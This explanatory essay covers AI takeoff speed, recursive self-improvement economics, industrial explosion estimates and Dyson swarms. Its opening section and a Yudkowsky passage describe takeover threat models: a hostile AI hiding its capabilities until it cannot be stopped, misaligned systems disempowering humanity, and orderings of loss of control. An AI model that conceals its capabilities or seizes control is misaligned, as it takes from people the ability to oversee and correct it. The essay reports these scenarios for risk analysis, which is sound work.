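# AI takeoff speed, Dyson spheres and human survival: what a superintelligent AI would build first

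## What do "takeoff" and "Dyson sphere" mean, and why ask about them together?

In writing about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *Dyson sphere* is a vast collection of solar collectors around a star, large enough to catch most of its light. The first term comes from AI forecasting and the second from the search for life around other stars. They now appear together because some people expect AI systems to learn to do AI research, grow far more capable within a few years, and then take apart asteroids or planets to build collectors around the Sun. Anyone who follows discussion of AI will meet some version of this forecast, according to *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The forecast raises the question of what would happen to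 people on Earth during these events.

### Takeoff

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. AI might help human engineers build it. Once AI systems can do AI research, they can produce better AI systems, which can do the next round of research faster or better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects it to run very fast. In an example that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect such minds to need the customary year and a half to produce their next generation of computer hardware. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that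 is great at it. The two have long disagreed about how much that slows the process.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. He focused on duration because it determines how much people can do in the meantime. If a takeoff lasted a few days, hardly anyone would notice what was happening, while several decades would leave time for new laws and institutions. For most purposes, a simpler division is more convenient, in which a fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow one takes years to decades.

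Two more terms help explain why people worry about the answer. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers and humanity want. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority in power to dominate all rivals, or in Bostrom's definition, to achieve "complete world domination". A government, a company or an AI system could hold it. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a long attempt to model takeoff economically, argues that a faster takeoff makes such an advantage more likely, because progress has less time to spread around the world and fewer groups have advanced AI at any moment. A faster takeoff also gives researchers less time to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still too weak to do great harm.

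Bostrom's categories need a start and an end point, and people disagree about where "roughly human ability" begins. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses economic growth instead. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. World output now takes roughly 20 to 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would bring faster global growth than anyone alive has seen.

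Davidson generalizes the test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical figures he uses, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since had ratios below 2. A ratio above 4 may have occurred once, around the beginning of agriculture, though the data for that period are poor. By this measure, a fast takeoff would break with about nine centuries of economic history. That is a reason to think it unlikely only if AI resembles the technologies of those centuries.

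Christiano's test measures what AI systems have already done to the economy, which can differ greatly from what they are able to do. Davidson therefore distinguishes a *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, from an *impact takeoff*, how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to comparable to that of the industrial revolution. His main measure of capabilities takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Could readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year, whether or not anyone has done it.

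AI's capabilities may grow faster than its impact for several reasons, of which regulation is the most familiar. Yudkowsky has suggested, seriously according to Astral Codex Ten, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. He adds that an AI with hostile aims would have reason to hide its capabilities until it could no longer be stopped. In either case, economic growth would look unremarkable until very late. Shortages of physical equipment could have a similar effect. In Davidson's growth model, if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay as they are, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold, because it can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

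The economic test can also return "fast" when the technology has made no sudden jump at all, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that AI products make up 0.3 per cent of world output and grow tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. After one year they amount to 3 per cent of the old economy and after two years to 30 per cent. In the third year they reach 300 per cent, and world output triples without any four-year doubling having finished beforehand. The AI sector has grown at a perfectly steady rate throughout. (A steady rate can still be a frightening one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point and still no place to ski.)

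The reverse is possible too. If businesses adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last, AI's impact can arrive over a shorter period than its capabilities took to develop. Davidson's extreme case is a world in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system disempowers humanity by force. Output figures are a lagging indicator in all these cases, which is a problem for people trying to judge how much warning they would get. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the same complaint in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, calling economic growth overrated as a measure of either.

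### Dyson's proposal

The idea of a Dyson sphere began as advice to astronomers from Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Two colleagues had proposed listening for radio signals from other civilizations. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a one-page paper in *Science*, Dyson suggested a way to find civilizations that were not sending signals.

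Dyson reasoned that any civilization astronomers detect has probably existed for millions of years, and that its population and industry will have expanded until matter or energy ran short. He took the limits for a solar system like ours to be the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire energy output. He argued that using resources on this scale "is not absurd". At 1 per cent growth a year, industry expands by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about as much energy as the Sun gives out in 800 years. The planet's mass, spread in a shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight. He thought it remarkable that these quantities were so consistent with one another.

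All the energy such a civilization collected would eventually have to leave as heat, so its star would look dark in visible light and bright in the infrared, at a wavelength of around 10 microns. Dyson wanted astronomers to look for that signal.

Dyson was thinking of living beings whose growing population strains their resources, and his 1 per cent growth rate was modest for a human economy. He claimed only that this may have happened in other systems, writing, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system". In a 2008 interview, which Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recalls, he described the sphere as "a little joke". People who now forecast a Dyson sphere around the Sun use his energy budget, but they expect growth to come from machines that build more machines rather than from a growing population.

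The word "shell" in the paper misled readers, who pictured a solid ball with a star inside. Dyson corrected them in a follow-up letter the same year, saying that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and that he meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. Wright (2020), *Dyson Spheres*, a review by the astronomer Jason Wright, explains why a solid shell would fail. A uniform hollow sphere exerts no net gravitational pull on a star inside it, so the star exerts no net pull on the sphere, and nothing keeps the sphere centred. A small push would set it drifting until it struck the star, unless engines constantly held it in place. Sunlight would not push it back towards the centre either, because the star emits light equally in all directions, so a shell that absorbs all of that light receives no net momentum. Even a perfectly centred shell would be liable to buckle,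 because the star pulls each part of it inwards and the shell, unlike a planet, is not in orbit.

Separate collectors avoid all this, since each one orbits the Sun as an asteroid does. They also have an economic advantage, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), because builders can make them one at a time and the first ones deliver power while the rest are still under construction. Some of that power can go into making more collectors. A swarm that is one-thousandth complete already collects a thousandth of the intended sunlight, whereas a half-finished shell is useless. The exact name for an arrangement of separate collectors is "Dyson swarm", although "Dyson sphere" remains the popular name and Wright uses it for any large body of artificial material around a star.

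### How much energy is at stake

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev incorporated Dyson's idea into a scale of civilizations in 1964. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives his wording and figures. Type I is a civilization near "the level presently attained on the earth", which he put at 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts. A completed Dyson swarm is the standard example of Type II.

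Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Each whole step multiplies power by ten billion, from 10^16 watts at K = 1 to 10^26 watts at K = 2. The meaning of Type I has since drifted. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) explains that some authors reserve the term for a civilization that has mastered all the resources of its planet, and by that definition humanity is not yet Type I.

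Three amounts of power matter for what follows takeoff. The Sun emits about 3.828 × 10^26 watts, according to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026). Sunlight at Earth's distance carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, and Earth's disc has an area of 1.3 × 10^14 square metres, so the planet intercepts only about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. It reflects about 30 per cent of this back into space and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Humans used 19.6 terawatts, or about 2 × 10^13 watts, in 2021, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026).

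| | Power (watts) | K on Sagan's formula | Doublings from present human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.1 | about 12.5 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.06 | about 44 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Any date for a Dyson swarm depends strongly on the growth rate. At Dyson's 1 per cent a year, energy use doubles every 70 years, so the 44 doublings from present human use to a complete swarm would take about 3,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, they would take 44 years. Measured in doublings, the energy that Earth absorbs from the Sun is less than a third of the way from present human use to a complete swarm.

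### Why ask about them together

People who expect AI to expand into space often draw one of two comforting conclusions. Some infer that it will leave Earth alone, because the rest of the solar system has far more energy and material. Others suppose that humans would notice when it started dismantling a planet and have time to react.

Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, described two possible outcomes in a 2021 interview with Christiano. In one, all humans "wake up dead" one day. In the other, they remain confined to Earth while AI systems take the rest of the universe. A Dyson swarm could follow in both cases, so we can't tell from a forecast that AI will build one which outcome to expect. That depends on whether the AI has reason to harm people and whether people can still prevent it. Their ability to prevent it depends on three speeds that discussions of takeoff tend to conflate.

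"Takeoff" can refer to the growth of AI capability, which may or may not end quickly in superintelligence. It can also refer to the growth of physical industry. If machines can build more machines without human labour, output could accelerate into an industrial explosion, but factories, mines and rockets take longer to build than software. Epoch AI finds that researchers have thought hard about how good AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how long such an AI would need to build something as specific as a Dyson swarm.

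Humans have completely lost control once they can no longer change the outcome. This moment is called the point of no return, and it can pass without any visible event. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, could bring it about abruptly. It could also come through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture.

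The table lists every order in which superintelligence, an industrial explosion and the loss of control could arrive.

| First | Second | Third | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Loss of control | Industrial explosion | AI takes over while the economy still looks ordinary, and builds afterwards |
| Superintelligence | Industrial explosion | Loss of control | AI expands industry under human direction until humans can no longer stop it |
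| Loss of control | Superintelligence | Industrial explosion | Humans lose the power to halt AI development while AI is still near their own level |
| Loss of control | Industrial explosion | Superintelligence | Institutions hand their decisions to AI of roughly human ability, which then builds up industry |
| Industrial explosion | Superintelligence | Loss of control | Robots multiply first, and a much more capable AI later gains control of them |
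| Industrial explosion | Loss of control | Superintelligence | People lose their influence in an economy that machines already run |

Any of the three might also never happen. Harm to people has no column because it could happen at almost any stage. An AI that had gained control might kill people at once, leave them alone for years until its industry made the planet uninhabitable, or continue to spare them after the swarm was complete.

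## Is AI capability heading for a fast or a slow takeoff?

### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

At the end of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed in a series of posts and a few hours of live chat. Christiano argued that technologies usually improve gradually. If engineers can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and people would already have paid for it. Chess engines, ships and computers all improved this way. Even the Industrial Revolution is a smooth curve on a chart of British GDP, as Astral Codex Ten points out in its account of the exchange. Christiano therefore expects AI that visibly speeds up the economy to come well before AI that could transform the world in months. He held this view with moderate confidence, giving a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

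Yudkowsky replied that people looking back can nearly always find some measure on which progress was smooth, even when the results they care about jumped. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

He also thinks some inventions have thresholds. No slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one that worked. His main example is the human brain. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

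Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building tools, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies do select for useful abilities. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, someone will probably make it early, leaving fewer large jumps to find. Yudkowsky countered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. The abilities that helped them chip handaxes and outwit one another were also enough for nuclear engineering, which suggests that some small changes to a mind improve its performance in many fields at once.

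Christiano's point weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI has no such thresholds. Other analogies won't settle the question, because anyone can cite the Industrial Revolution to argue for a slow takeoff or the atomic bomb to argue for a fast one.

The years since have given each of them some support. AI systems of middling ability did come first, and they sold well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But it also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy would look ordinary until very late. Neither fact shows what happens once AI does most of the work of AI research, so we need to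 look at that feedback loop directly.

### When does the loop speed up?

Better AI software speeds up progress in this loop by doing more research in a given time. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work, which slows progress down.

The balance depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Quality" here means efficiency, so software of twice the quality gets the same results from half the computation. Suppose the stock of computer chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so that monthly research effort is proportional to software quality.

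If one doubling of effort brings r doublings of quality, then one doubling of quality takes 1/r doublings of effort. Cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and so each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. In the meantime the software has become twice as good and does research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

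2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

This is less than 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table gives some values. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
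| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |

A modest difference in r can therefore separate a takeoff of months from one of years. The starting pace also matters. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, or doubled about every seven and a half months. If the first doubling took that long, ten doublings would take about two years even at r = 2. A fast takeoff from software alone requires either r well above 1 or research that is already moving much faster when the loop closes.

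A *software intelligence explosion* is a runaway loop of this kind that needs no additional chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that one is possible, because past research has improved AI algorithms quickly enough to suggest that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) takes r to lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden also guessed ranges for how much faster research would go at the moment of full automation and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, then ran their model many times with values drawn from all these ranges. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more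 than ten years' progress would.

These probabilities are no more reliable than the guesses they are based on. To estimate the limits of software, Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the answers. He later conceded in a comment that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

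The value of r is also poorly known. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the boundary. But they list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, r would be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

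### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

The derivation assumed that research effort grows in step with software quality. Critics object that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thinking. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers must share the chips that a thousand people used before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about nine-tenths of its research and development computing power for experiments and only a tenth for final training runs.

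How much this slows the loop depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. If AI researchers can choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, they may make much more progress with a fixed stock of chips. If every new idea needs a large test, extra researchers soon add almost nothing. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson also considered the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a system from scratch, and concluded that workarounds could still let the loop run away.

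OpenAI has since asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These survey answers are weak evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times as much AI labour, where chips would be by far the scarcer resource.

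Another difficulty is that some improvements to algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, where an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute, improving the algorithms further adds nothing until someone builds more chips. If real progress behaves at all like this, some of the past progress credited to software depended on hardware growth, and r with hardware fixed is lower than it looks.

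AI could also improve the hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that if the software loop stalls, AI could still design better chips and eventually do all the work of producing them. These hardware loops might start more gradually but later become very fast. The paper estimates that each loop could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. A chip shortage would then delay the takeoff but not prevent it, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly machines can build factories.

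### How much of AI research does AI do?

One widely used measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, could work for "at least" 16 hours and was close to the limit of what the existing tasks can measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. We can't tell from a lower bound whether the trend is getting steeper, which matters for judging whether a fast takeoff is under way. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, because that evidence is inside the companies.

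In September 2026 Anthropic published figures from its R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, though none reached AL5.

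*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. An AI that overrates its own part in the work would inflate the result, but the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large for a constant bias to explain all of it.

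Even an accurate index would not measure the speed of research. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led had taken no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have moved only about 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining step limits the overall speed, and at Anthropic that step is now human code review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. When Anthropic published the index, it had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

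Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying confidential research at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining results from unreleased models. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training on its own.

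The margin of error is wide: according to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Globaia also notes that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before its public share offering and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 per cent figure. The finding deserves weight because METR had access that no other outside group has reported, but nobody has yet repeated it at another company.

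OpenAI's figures from the same autumn support the same conclusion. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still struggled to launch training runs, succeeding only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for monitoring them.

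They do worse at having new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a new training technique and compared the results with a human-authored paper that the models had never seen. The paper's technique lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's gains. This is an early result based on a single paper. The bar was also high, since the paper describes a human project that worked, and many don't. But an AI would have to master inventing techniques before the loop could run without people.

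### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the data available in September 2026. The formula for r assumed that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. They instead estimated how much improvements in AI actually help researchers. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. If r equals 1, the loop sustains itself when those 6.5 points multiply research effort by at least 2.7, an increase of roughly 15 per cent for each point.

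The paper puts the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The paper describes the fourfold estimate as very likely too high, so the true figure would be lower.

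On these numbers, the loop has a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain the pace of progress by itself. If the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing, each doubling of software efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose, for example, that the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. Each of the last four would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

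A loop can speed research up a great deal without sustaining itself, so this result is compatible with METR's finding that progress has nearly doubled in speed. If a loop has half the strength needed to sustain itself, each gain leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. As long as companies continue to add people and chips at the usual rate, such a loop eventually doubles the pace of progress and then holds it there. METR's figure of 1.9 is about what this loop would produce, but a much stronger loop could also produce it in its early stages. To tell them apart, METR would have to see whether the pace levels off or continues to rise.

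Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects the pace of AI progress to rise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he takes METR's result to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The result makes earlier forecasts look cautious. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Only 15 months later, progress at Anthropic may have doubled in speed, although METR was measuring benchmark results rather than effective compute. Still, a single change of pace with such a wide margin of error is a weak basis for extrapolating to AI research done without humans.

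The acceleration could also stop partway. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. AI might then become superhuman at raising benchmark scores but improve slowly at work that has no clear test, and the effect on the economy might be small. A narrow advance could still lead to a broad one if, for instance, the AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

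The measurements so far fit Christiano's account of the approach to superintelligence, since AI that is mediocre at improving itself has clearly come before AI that is great at it. They don't show that the last stage will be slow, because the laboratories are still measuring people working with AI assistants, and r matters most once the people are no longer needed. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* took a similar view at the end of November 2026. It says that people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

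AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how that spending is divided.

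## How fast could industry grow once machines do all the work?

However quickly AI software improves, it will start with the factories, mines and power stations people have already built. An industrial explosion would need its own feedback loop, in which machines make more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that this loop would start later than the software loop and run more slowly at first.

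### Why factories would lag behind software

AI research consists of a fairly narrow range of tasks, all done on a computer, and plenty of documents and meeting notes show how people do them. Physical work is more varied, and data about it is expensive to collect, so Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than AI research.

Building the machines also takes time. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system once it has trained it, but even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, it would still need years to make millions of them. Training an AI system takes months, while a new factory usually takes a year or two to build. Robots are also improving more slowly, with their efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

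Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, thinks that AI will master physical work soon after it masters office work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. Until recently, these machines could neither see nor think. An AI that could do every remote job, including those requiring spatial reasoning and real-time control, could also operate a robot. If Binder is right, most of industry's lag behind software will come from the time it takes to build things.

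### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and give advice as they worked, while other systems reorganised whole factories. They estimate that this could double the average worker's output, partly because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better management could triple output again, which is roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Output could double once more if office workers moved into manual jobs after AI took over their own. Together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold, which they suggest could happen within a few years.

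This estimate looks optimistic. The three gains probably overlap, since a well-run firm is likely to have productive workers already. Twice as many manual workers would need more tools or more shifts, and some former office workers might refuse the jobs. The estimate is also well above the fourfold gain that Davidson's own growth model allows from cognitive labour alone.

Even a tenfold gain would happen only once, because people can't keep getting more efficient and their numbers grow slowly. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace them. Factories must together be able to produce everything needed to build more factories, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. One factory might make motors and another the tools that cut motor parts.

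Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long a fully automated industry would take to double for the first time. One way compares the value that factories produce each year with the value of the equipment they use. A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new equipment every year could double in a year. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years.

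(The note prints both amounts in billions, which must be a slip. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series that sets out his calculations in detail, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. He uses tables from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the source of the note's figures too. A total of $5.4 billion would leave manufacturing with one five-thousandth of the country's equipment. The doubling time is the same either way.)

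Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Large factories can take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of labour. But automated factories could run all night, and they think superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is about a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from their guess about better management.

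The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which manufacturers might spread over ten years. If the number of factories had to double every year, the robots would have to cover that cost about ten times as fast. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, though savings on human cognitive labour could bring it back to about a year.

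Davidson and Hadshar give this second method less weight. They conclude in their main text that the doubling time would be about a year, but in an appendix they put it at "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. A doubling time of one or two years would be fast for the whole of industry, but some single products, including solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

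### Fruit flies and learning curves

The third stage is nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things at an atomic scale. Small things are generally quicker to make, and some bacteria double within hours. But bacteria are probably too simple to build a modern economy, so Davidson and Hadshar looked for fast-breeding animals with brains. At 29°C a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, which are stronger and smarter, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines could eventually double in days or weeks, and they treat this as an upper limit on how fast machines could multiply.

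Epoch AI accepts that animals prove fast physical doubling is possible but considers them weak evidence about machines. A fruit fly in a laboratory eats food that someone has prepared for it, whereas machines would have to mine and refine their own materials. Animals don't set a firm limit on how fast machines could double either, because evolution wouldn't necessarily have produced the fastest replicator that physics allows.

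For the number of robots to double in weeks rather than a year, robots would have to become much cheaper to make. Manufacturing costs tend to fall as companies produce more. Using figures from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, as it does for the economy as a whole. If the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the following three would take three months each. After 12 doublings, which would take a little over five and a half years, the number of robots would be doubling about every three weeks.

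Learning curves can't be extended this far with any confidence. Davidson and Hadshar extend theirs until robots use 5 per cent of the solar energy that reaches Earth. At the fastest rate of learning, the doubling time falls below one second, which is absurd. They also acknowledge that if one essential type of factory or machine improved slowly, it could hold back all the others.

The third stage also depends on new inventions, which may become harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises this objection, citing evidence that research productivity is falling sharply. Superhuman researchers might overcome the problem, but forecasts of nanotechnology depend on the assumption that they would.

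### The fastest rate at which an economy can copy itself

Binder avoids this problem by leaving out new inventions. He assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. His calculation uses input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed these tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The 2017 tables cover 402 US industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

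The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An invented economy with only two goods, machines and steel, shows the idea. Suppose that producing one unit of either good per year ties up 1 unit of the same good and 0.5 units of the other. An economy that makes one unit of each per year then needs a stock of 1.5 machines and 1.5 units of steel. A year's output adds one unit to each stock, so the growth rate is

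1 / 1.5 = 0.67 a year

If growth is continuous, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.67, or 1.04 years.

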